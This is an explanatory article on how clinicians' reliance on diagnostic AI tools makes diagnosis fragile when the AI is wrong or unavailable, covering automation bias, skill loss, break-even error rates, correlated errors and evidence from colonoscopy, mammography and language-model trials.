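# When diagnostic AI is wrong or unavailable: how reliance makes diagnosis fragile, and how to prepare

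## What does it mean for a diagnostic team of clinicians and AI to be fragile?

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in a patient's images, test results or written history and produces output that a clinician uses to reach a diagnosis. The clinician normally still makes the decision, so success depends on the clinicians, the tool and the working routine that joins them. Together these form a human-AI diagnostic system, which should be judged by its diagnoses. Such a system is fragile if it does well while the AI is right and running, but loses a great deal of diagnostic quality or capacity when the AI is wrong or unavailable. A clinic that diagnoses badly under all conditions is not fragile in this sense.

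The tools do several jobs. Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks suspected lesions on an image or live video. Medtronic's GI Genius, for example, highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 2021 as the first AI system for detecting growths in the bowel. Other software sorts a radiologist's worklist by moving suspicious scans to the top, such as head scans that show signs of bleeding. Report-drafting tools write a first version of a chest X-ray report for a radiologist to correct and sign. Large language models can suggest diagnoses from a written case history, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did in the kidney-disease trial described below.

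What a failure looks like depends on the tool's job. If a worklist tool stops, the queue goes back to order of arrival and the main loss is time. If a detection tool misses a polyp, the endoscopist sees an unmarked image, as they would if the bowel were healthy.

Studies in this field often report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader or tool flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it clears. Suppose 1,000 women attend breast screening and 10 have cancer. A reader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would find nine of the cancers, miss one, and recall 99 healthy women for further tests. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a reader who cleared everyone would be right 99% of the time but find no cancers.

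In colonoscopy, sensitivity is hard to measure directly because nobody knows how many adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) an endoscopist missed. The substitute is the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher ADRs are less likely to die of bowel cancer after the examination.

### How well these systems do when the AI is running

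In the largest recent test, the US Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with GI Genius between October 2022 and February 2023, while 97 others served as controls. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared over 334,000 colonoscopies from before and after. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the equipped sites and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the control sites. After adjustment for other differences, having the device available multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 1.22 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28).

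Adenoma detection rates rose by a similar amount at every level of starting skill, even among endoscopists who began above 65%. Dominitz had expected weaker endoscopists to gain the most, he said in an interview for GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Among endoscopists who began below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it at sites with the AI tool, compared with 20% at control sites.

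The device did not help endoscopists find more sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, and the number of cancers found did not differ significantly. The researchers had no record of whether the device was on during any given procedure, so they measured the effect of having it in the room. ReachMD reports a randomised trial of another program, EndoMind, in German private practices, which found no significant gain. Its ten examiners had each performed more than 10,000 colonoscopies, and they saw 914 patients in the trial. A trial of that size would often miss an improvement of four percentage points, so its result is compatible with the gain found for the first device.

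The second result comes from written cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them nephrologists. One group worked alone. The other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. Clinicians working alone had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of responses, compared with 57.5% for clinicians with GPT-5 and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

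The tool helped a good deal, but clinicians often didn't use its correct answers. In 178 responses, the clinician started with a wrong answer while GPT-5 had the right one, and clinicians corrected only 85 of them. Harm seems to have been rare, since only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. But the 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those where GPT-5 was also right, so this figure doesn't measure how often wrong advice misleads people.

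In the trial's GPT-5 group, the clinicians' first answers, written before they saw any suggestion, were right only 25.4% of the time, well below the 37.2% in the control group, where clinicians worked alone. The GPT-5 group may have tried less hard because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. The trial was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. The size of the improvement therefore depends on the baseline. It is 32 points over the clinicians' own first answers and 20 points over the control group.

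The same pattern appears outside kidney disease. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. Where the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

### Right, wrong and absent

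When a clinician works with AI, the AI may be right, wrong or unavailable. A network failure, a withdrawn licence or a software fault, among other causes, can make it unavailable.

Wrong advice from a diagnostic tool can affect clinicians differently from no advice. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed cancer-marking software for mammograms and warned against treating the two cases as one, because nobody had shown that a reader given wrong advice performs the same as a reader given none. A radiologist who has learnt that the software marks most cancers may take the absence of a mark as a sign that a film is clear and look less closely, but cannot be misled in this way when the software is off. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion or the absence of one against other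 evidence, measure this effect directly. In one of them, *Upskilling or deskilling?*, radiology residents' scoring errors grew along with the AI's until the AI's errors became gross.

An average over all three conditions hides the second and third because it weights each condition by how often it occurs. If the AI is wrong on one case in twenty and off for two or three days a year, almost all of the yearly figure comes from cases where it was running and right. With a better tool, the second and third conditions are rarer and count for even less. The Veterans figures are this kind of average, since they cover colonoscopies at sites with the device regardless of what the device did in each one. Dominitz and colleagues state that the device's effect on endoscopists' own skill remains undetermined.

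*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that the rare conditions in which automation fails should worry us more as automation improves. The paper discusses chemical plants and similar industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the rest, mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails. But skills decay without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they rarely need it. An experienced operator who has spent a long time watching an automatic plant may in effect have become an inexperienced one. The operator must also take over when something has gone wrong with the process, which requires more skill than usual.

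Bainbridge also cited evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual monitoring for much more than half an hour if very little happens. Operators who take over also need a sense of what the plant is doing, and manual operators used to come in a quarter to half an hour early to get it. She noted that the operators of her day still relied on skills they had learnt through manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

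Bainbridge's argument about plants applies only partly to diagnosis. An endoscopist with CADe still steers the instrument and looks at the whole bowel, and so keeps practising much of the job. A tool that removed normal films before any radiologist saw them would be much closer to Bainbridge's plant. A clinic's outage also differs from a plant emergency because all the work comes back at once, including the easy cases. The loss of practice carries over most clearly. Dominitz compared CADe to blind-spot indicators in cars and asked whether drivers who depend on them have more accidents in a car without them. The editorial published with the Veterans study, which Calafiore summarises, raised the concern that the device could become a crutch for trainees, hiding a lack of skill until somebody takes it away.

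### The arithmetic of reliance

A little algebra shows how much can hide in an average. Let e be the AI's error rate, the share of cases on which its output is wrong. Let R be the accuracy of the assisted clinician on cases where the AI is right, and W the accuracy of the same clinician on cases where it is wrong. While the AI is running,

assisted accuracy = (1 − e)R + eW.

This is a weighted average of the two kinds of case. Strigini and colleagues wrote the same identity in terms of failures instead of successes. "Accuracy" can mean sensitivity if one counts only diseased cases, or specificity if one counts only healthy ones.

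Now let U be unassisted accuracy, and assume for the moment that it is the same on both kinds of case. The assisted clinician does better than the unassisted one as long as (1 − e)R + eW is greater than U. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the break-even error rate:

break-even e = (R − U) / (R − W).

In a hypothetical clinic, suppose clinicians are right in 80% of cases on their own, 90% when they use an AI that is right, and 50% when they use one that is wrong. The break-even error rate for the AI is then 10/40, or 25%. If the AI errs on 5% of cases, assisted accuracy is 88%. If its error rate rises to 30%, for instance because the clinic's patients have changed, assisted accuracy falls to 78%, and the clinic would do better to switch the tool off.

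In the 5% case, the AI is right for 950 of 1,000 patients and wrong for 50. When it is right, clinicians make 855 correct diagnoses, 95 more than they would have made alone. When it is wrong, they make 25, compared with the 40 they would have made alone. Overall, the clinic gains 80 correct diagnoses, but someone who saw only that total would not know that 15 were lost to wrong advice.

The formula also shows how much clinicians gain from being able to tell good advice from bad. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, models a clinician who follows the AI with a fixed probability r, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise relies on independent judgement. Then R is r + (1 − r)U and W is (1 − r)U, so the break-even rate is 1 − U, whatever the value of r. The tool therefore helps clinicians who cannot tell good advice from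 bad only if it errs less often than they do. With U at 0.80, its error rate must be below 0.20. The clinicians in the invented example break even at 0.25 because they are somewhat more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice.

Tajima also estimates that novice nurses on complex tasks would need an AI with an accuracy of about 0.89 to keep errors below 10%. This estimate deserves little weight because the data on reliance came from online workers guessing the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima largely concedes the point by calling the thresholds illustrative.

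So far the AI has always been running. Suppose next that the clinic has used it for some years, that unassisted accuracy has sunk through reliance from 0.80 to 0.74, and that 1% of the year's cases fall in an outage. Everything else stays as before, with the AI wrong on 5% of cases. Accuracy over the year is

0.99 × 0.88 + 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.8786.

If the clinicians had kept their skill, the figure would have been 0.8792. The difference is six diagnoses in 10,000, far too small for a clinic to notice in its annual statistics. But on the day of the outage, accuracy is 0.74. A clinic that sees 100 patients that day makes 26 wrong diagnoses, compared with 12 on a normal day and the 20 it would have made during the outage if its clinicians had kept their skill.

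Loss of skill also raises the break-even rate. When clinicians' unassisted performance falls from 0.80 to 0.74, the rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40. A clinic should originally have switched off a tool that is wrong on 30% of cases, but its clinicians now do better with that tool than without it. Judged against their current unassisted performance, the tool looks more valuable the more skill they have lost by relying on it. A fair evaluation needs a record of how well clinicians did before the tool arrived, or a comparison group that never had it.

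This analysis assumes that R, W and U vary independently, which is optimistic. Clinicians who have lost some ability to diagnose alone have presumably also lost some ability to notice when the AI is wrong, so W would fall along with U. Strigini and colleagues made the related point that if a tool becomes more dependable, readers may become less attentive, and the old values of R and W would no longer hold.

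The break-even rate is a useful warning line only if a clinic can tell whether e is above or below it, and a model whose accuracy has fallen may keep producing output that looks normal. Bainbridge advised designers to make automatic systems fail obviously.

### Comparing like with like

The simple break-even formula assumes that clinicians working without AI are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. This is usually false, because some cases, such as a faint tumour in dense tissue, are hard for both software and people. Clinicians working alone would likely also have erred on many of the cases the AI gets wrong, so a low W does not by itself show that the AI did any harm.

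There is evidence that the cases AI gets wrong are also harder for physicians. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models from 2024 on 2,133 written cases. Physicians working without AI listed the right diagnosis in about 51% of cases overall, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given model had missed. Anyone who compared a W of, say, 0.35 with the overall 0.51 would therefore blame the AI for a drop that occurs even when physicians work without it.

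To put this right, split U in two: unassisted accuracy on the cases the AI gets right, and unassisted accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. Wrong advice does harm only to the extent that W falls below the second of these. The break-even rate becomes

break-even e = gain / (gain + harm),

where the gain is R minus unassisted accuracy on the first group, and the harm is unassisted accuracy on the second group minus W. Keep R at 0.90 and W at 0.50, and suppose that clinicians alone are right on 0.80 of the cases the AI gets right but only 0.55 of those it gets wrong. The gain is 0.10 and the harm 0.05, so the break-even rate is about 0.67, where the simple formula gave 0.25. The mistake can also run the other way. If the AI fails on cases that people find easy, perhaps because a new scanner produces images unlike those it was built on, the harm is greater than a comparison with the overall U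 would suggest.

Strigini and colleagues used an invented example to show how pooled figures can mislead. In it, 90% of cancers are easy to spot and 10% are difficult, and the software misses 7% of the easy ones and 41% of the difficult ones. Across all the cancers, readers fail on about 16% of those the software marked and 46% of those it missed, a gap of some 30 points that looks like heavy dependence on the software. But the gap is only 4 points on the easy cancers (14% against 18%) and 50 points on the difficult ones, so most of the reliance is concentrated in a tenth of the cases. They cautioned that even within one class, a gap may mean only that the class still mixes easier and harder films. An experiment avoids this problem by showing comparable readers the same case with right advice, with wrong advice and with none.

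### When both are wrong on the same case

If clinicians and the AI find the same cases difficult, the argument against the AI is weaker in one respect, but so is the main protection that a clinician is supposed to provide. When both tend to err on the same cases, neither can catch what the other has missed.

The size of this effect follows from the definition of correlation. Write h for the clinician's error rate, e as before for the AI's, and ρ for the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when they err independently and 1 when they always err together. As Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, set out, the probability that both are wrong is

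he + ρ√(h(1 − h)e(1 − e)).

They give the example of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate. Their errors have a correlation of 0.8 if they trained at the same institution and share diagnostic habits, and 0.4 if their expertise differs. The same calculation applies to a radiologist and an AI program. Over 2,000 cases, the first reader makes 500 errors, which divide as follows.

| Correlation of errors | Both readers wrong | Second reader right where the first is wrong |
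|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 375 |
| 0.4 | 275 | 225 |
| 0.8 | 425 | 75 |

The second reader is equally accurate in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, that reader gives the team a chance to catch 75 of the 500 errors, compared with 375 if the two readers erred independently. Someone must still judge correctly which reader is right when they disagree.

Guo and colleagues go further and derive a threshold of correlation above which no rule for combining two answers by confidence can beat the better partner. The idea is broadly sound, but their simple formula for the threshold holds only for readers who are not much better than a coin toss, and they tested the theory on everyday pictures, not on patients. The table does not depend on their theory, which also leaves out discussion in which two people reach an answer that neither began with.

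In the cases studied by Zöller and colleagues, the errors of physicians and AI models overlapped substantially but not completely. The best of the five models missed about 34% of cases, and physicians missed 49%. If these errors had been independent, both would have missed about 17% of cases. The published ranges imply that both missed about 24%. Their errors still differed enough that using software to combine their answers gave better results than either achieved alone.

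A much smaller comparison came out worse. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested physicians and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, on 40 cases, counting a group of physicians as right if more than half of its members were. Before the physicians saw the model's answers, there were 13 cases that only the model got right, four that everyone got wrong, and none that a physician group got right and the model got wrong. The model's answers could therefore help the physicians, but at group level the physicians' answers could not correct any of the model's errors. With assistance, the number of cases that everyone got wrong fell from four to three.

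In breast screening, software and radiologists seem to make different kinds of errors. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the two had disagreed. The cancers that the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those that the radiologists missed had a median size of 21 mm. Because the researchers selected cancers on which the two disagreed, the sample cannot show how often both miss the same cancer. It does suggest that the software's errors are not just a subset of the radiologists' errors.

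How often a second reader catches an error also depends on the type of error. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* measured how often the second radiologist corrected false alarms raised by the AI. The rate was 63% for benign macrocalcifications (coarse specks of calcium) and 21% for benign masses, so a single average would not describe either type accurately.

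A more accurate tool is therefore not always more useful. In Strigini and colleagues' invented example, readers miss 18.9% of cancers overall. If the software missed only a tenth as many easy cancers, readers would still miss 18.7% overall, because they were finding most of the easy ones anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which make up only a tenth of the total, would lower the figure to 17.1%. The experiments in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) fit this reasoning, since AI assistance helped less in a task where the AI's mistakes more closely resembled people's.

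The correlation between two readers' errors depends on how they work together as well as on the cases. Even readers with quite different weaknesses will make the same mistakes if one sees the other's answer first and adopts it. In the experiments just mentioned, people always saw the AI's answer before attempting the problem, and the researchers suggested withholding it until people had committed to an answer. This keeps the second opinion independent but takes somewhat longer, and it is one of several working arrangements that researchers have since compared. A hospital that buys software whose errors differ usefully from its radiologists' can lose the benefit just because of the order in which the two opinions appear on the screen.

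## What do clinicians do when the AI is confidently wrong?

A diagnostic tool can mislead a clinician by what it reports or by what it leaves out. Ordering a biopsy because the software marked a harmless shadow is an error of commission, and missing a tumour because the software didn't mark it is an error of omission. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) uses "commission" only when clinicians follow wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. This narrower definition is useful because a clinician might have reached the same wrong answer alone, in which case the advice did no harm.

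In most of the experiments below, the tool gave no sign of doubt, and its wrong output looked just like its right output.

### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

A pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, measured errors of omission most directly. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers first interpreted mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same mammograms with a commercial detection tool, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and outlined any that scored 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds.

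In the final set of 60 cases, the software had marked 26 cancers correctly and missed 14. It had raised false alarms on 14 healthy cases and left the other six unmarked. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unassisted (about ten cancers) to 39% with the tool (five or six cancers; p = 0.002). The same readers judged the same films both times, so the difficulty of the films cannot explain the fall.

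Readers unexpectedly did better on those 14 healthy cases when the software wrongly marked them. Specificity rose from 21% to 39% (p = 0.004), so the typical reader cleared five or six of the cases, compared with three when working alone. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, but only two did when the software displayed three prompts, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A low score beside a prompt may have reassured readers more than the prompt alarmed them.

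The results could also reflect a change in the readers' habits. All ten worked unassisted first and with AI second. If they had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, they would have cleared more healthy cases and missed more cancers whatever the software did. The eye-tracking data are some evidence against this. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of the field, Sánchez (2026) notes that the readers' gaze changed only where the prompts were wrong. A general change of habit would probably have shown up on the other films too.

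Readers' gaze changed only slightly. On the cancers that the software missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, and the fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These are drops of about 6% and 4%, while the number of cancers found fell by nearly half. Less searching therefore probably explains only part of the fall in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

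The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had ten readers and 14 missed cancers. The software was also wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, an error rate no clinic would tolerate. Sánchez classifies the result as a signal from a single study, not a demonstrated effect.

Even so, the figures can illustrate how automation bias leads readers to miss the same cancers as the software. Suppose that a tool misses 100 of every 1,000 cancers, and that readers behave on those 100 as the Nottingham readers did. Readers working without the tool would miss 29 of them, while readers who could see its output would miss 61.

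To make up for those 32 extra misses, the readers would have to find 32 more of the 900 cancers that the software marks, a gain in sensitivity of about 3.6 percentage points. A good tool could well achieve that. The calculation is only an illustration, since it combines an invented miss rate with medians from a small and deliberately difficult set of films, and leaves out the second radiologist who reads each mammogram in many screening programmes.

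### Wrong categories on images

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed a new AI system was advising them, but the researchers had simulated it. Its suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

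| Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally when the AI's advice was right, but differed when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most easily persuaded that a mammogram was more suspicious than it was. They scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias towards too high a category, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch said he had expected wrong advice to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised by its effect on the very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years of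 practice.

The experiment had no unassisted readings for comparison. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read, that could explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 80% to 20%. BI-RADS categories help determine a patient's next steps, but a wrong category is not necessarily a missed cancer, and some errors on the scale matter more than others.

A larger experiment did record how its participants performed unassisted. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether the skin around a wound was macerated (softened by moisture). The participants first worked without AI, then made 1,338 further decisions with recommendations from an image classifier, some of them wrong. The odds of a correct decision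 were ten times as high after a right recommendation as after a wrong one. If clinicians were right 30% of the time after wrong advice, for example, tenfold odds would mean they were right 81% of the time after right advice.

Overall, the participants did not perform clearly better or worse with the classifier than before, although its advice strongly influenced them in both directions. Their unassisted performance significantly predicted their accuracy, but their trust in AI did not. What they knew about the tool in advance may also have mattered. Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, an earlier report that appears to use the same procedure, states that participants knew they would receive recommendations but not that some could be wrong.

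### Wrong advice from language models

The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how deliberate errors in a language model's advice affect physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Its 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model's suggestions. One group received unaltered suggestions. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, required that graders not know which group a physician belonged to.

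The physicians who received the corrupted advice reasoned less accurately, even though they had taken the course and consulting the model was optional. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI. The comparison group had good advice available on the three altered cases, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of useful advice.

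In a trial in Spain, 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). An AI assistant running on the language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and generated possible diagnoses during the conversation, and a random draw determined whether the physician could see them. Because the assistant generated diagnoses even when they were hidden, the researchers could count how often physicians reached its wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

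Physicians often gave the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant even when they couldn't see its advice. In 47 of the consultations without visible advice, the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, and the physician gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%). Where physicians could see the advice, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 (57%). Given the 40% rate without visible advice, physicians would probably have made most of those 29 errors anyway.

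After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, the rates were 38.8% and 55.8%. The 17-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +36.8 (P = .09), so the trial is compatible with anything from no over-reliance to a near doubling of these shared errors. Cusacovich and colleagues call the difference a possible signal, which seems right.

Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was right from 62.3% to 74.6%. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from the harder half of the cases, and on the easiest quarter physicians did 7.7 points worse with the assistant than without it. This may be because they made few errors on easy cases for the assistant to correct, and had many right answers that it could lead them to change. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.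 The physicians without it could not look anything up, which probably made the benefit appear larger than it would be in a clinic with reference books and a search engine.

Both trials used physicians who had finished their training or were close to it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared junior and senior trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with a line giving the AI's estimate of cancer risk. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had generated the cases, and two radiologists had checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong estimate. Half the residents saw each version, so the comparison holds case difficulty constant.

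Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sensible and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. In the worst result, the accuracy of early-stage residents fell from 92% to 48% when the AI gave too low a risk for a malignant lesion. Each group had only ten members, and the cases were fictional descriptions, so the exact numbers should not carry much weight.

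Surprisingly, senior trainees resisted wrong advice almost completely, while Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not. The tasks may explain the difference. The residents read a written description of the lesion, and a resident who knows what it implies can see at once that a very different risk estimate does not fit. A radiologist looking at an ambiguous mammogram has no such text to compare with the advice. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and gross errors are easier to notice, as the residents in *Upskilling or deskilling?* also showed. When the estimate was wrong, advanced residents' median confidence in it dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale, whereas early-stage residents' confidence dropped only from 4 to 3.

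### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms but measured few of them. Reduced searching has the best support, from the Nottingham eye-tracking data. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes earlier work on aviation that said automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. The eye-tracking data are consistent with this, although the change was too small to explain the missed cancers by itself.

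Anchoring means starting from a suggested answer and adjusting it too little. In Dratsch's experiment, readers who saw a wrong BI-RADS category tended to end up with a wrong one. They may have anchored on it or simply let the software decide, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. A physician's own first impression can also be an anchor. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that physicians had held on to their initial diagnoses and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but did not test this.

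The effort of checking probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which people deferred to automated advice more as it became harder to verify. A radiologist can check a marked region by looking at it, but Sánchez argues that a physician checking a language model's diagnosis needs much the same reasoning as to reach one independently. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why assistance has worked better for spotting lesions than for open-ended diagnosis.

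The same reasoning may explain why omissions are so hard to catch in detection work. A reader can check a false mark directly, and the Nottingham readers often did so and dismissed it. When the software misses an abnormality, the reader can catch the error only by searching the whole film as if the software were not there.

Many people worry that fluent, assured wording makes language models especially persuasive. This is plausible, but Sánchez found no study that had tested it directly. The trials described above varied whether the advice was right, not how confidently it was worded.

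Clinicians can also be misled by wrong advice from people. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent. But an AI's mistakes can spread more widely, because one program may advise every clinician in a department and a mistake in it can reach all of them in the same week.

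When a diagnostic AI is confidently wrong, clinicians may become less accurate without feeling less sure. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions and then saw the output of a fictitious AI. When that output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct management plans by 29 points, yet the practitioners' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. A clinician who checks the AI only when in doubt may therefore fail to check it when it is wrong.

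### Whether explanations protect clinicians

If clinicians follow wrong advice because they cannot easily check it, an explanation should help. Many tools provide one, either as a heat map over the region that influenced the output or as a written rationale. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that written explanations may let physicians understand and verify why the model suggests a diagnosis.

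The main test of how clinicians respond to wrong AI advice is a randomised study that Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians read nine descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They judged two of the cases without AI, as a baseline. Predictions from a standard model improved their accuracy, but those from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased reduced it by 11.3 percentage points.

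Visual or written explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to Liu and colleagues, who cite Jabbour's study. One reason may be that software often constructs the explanation afterwards, as an approximation of the model's actual computation. Sánchez notes that different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Such an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive without helping the clinician see that it is wrong. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists followed the simulated system's wrong recommendations even though it could display a heat map, but the experiment did not test what they would have done without one.

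LMU Klinikum (2026), a university hospital in Munich, described a more encouraging study, in which radiologists worked either alone or with one of three kinds of output from a language model: a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the findings for and against. They were most accurate with the step-by-step account. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* similarly found that physicians did best when AI advice came with annotations on the image, but all the advice in that experiment was correct, so it did not test whether annotations help when the AI is wrong.

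An explanation that only made people accept more advice would still raise accuracy in any study where the advice was mostly right, so it could be mistaken for one that improved their judgement. To tell the two apart, researchers need to report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation. A written explanation that refers to visible features of the image could plausibly improve judgement, because a radiologist can compare each claim with the scan, but Jabbour's result is a reason not to assume that it would.

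### Whether laboratory conditions exaggerate the effect

An obvious objection to these experiments is that they don't resemble clinical practice. The AI was wrong on 47% of cases in the Nottingham study, 30% of the main set in Dratsch's study and 38% in the simulated consultations. Several of the experiments used invented advice, and no patient's health depended on the answers.

Rates like these certainly exaggerate the total harm, which depends on how often the software is wrong. The largest trial of AI in breast screening, which Sánchez summarises, randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% with standard double reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were, if anything, slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. The Nottingham study therefore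 doesn't show that AI-supported screening misses more cancers overall.

A high error rate in an experiment could bias the measured harm per wrong suggestion in either direction. Clinicians who see many mistakes may grow suspicious and resist more of them. If so, the experiments understate the harm from each mistake by a reliable tool, whose users have had months of good advice and little reason to double-check it. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* is closer to ordinary conditions, with wrong advice on only three of 21 ear images. Overall accuracy rose from 64% without the advice to 75% with it. Participants already found those three images harder than the rest without the advice, and the gap widened when they saw it. Part of the widening may come from better performance on the other 18 images, so it does not by itself show that the three wrong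 suggestions did harm.

Harder-than-usual cases probably do inflate the harm per error, since an unsure clinician has more reason to defer to the AI. An experienced radiologist is unlikely to dismiss an obvious cancer because the software didn't mark it. But clinicians in these studies knew that someone was recording their answers, and they often had little else to do. On a busy shift, they have less time to check the AI.

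Studies that let a real model make its own errors give a better idea of the harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise. They corrected 384 initial errors and gave up a right diagnosis after a conflicting recommendation 13 times. Those 13 were at least 28% of the right diagnoses that wrong advice put at risk, because on the published counts a clinician who was right saw a wrong recommendation at most 46 times. Clinicians also abandoned 33 right diagnoses that the model had agreed with, so wrong advice was not the only reason they changed their minds for the worse.

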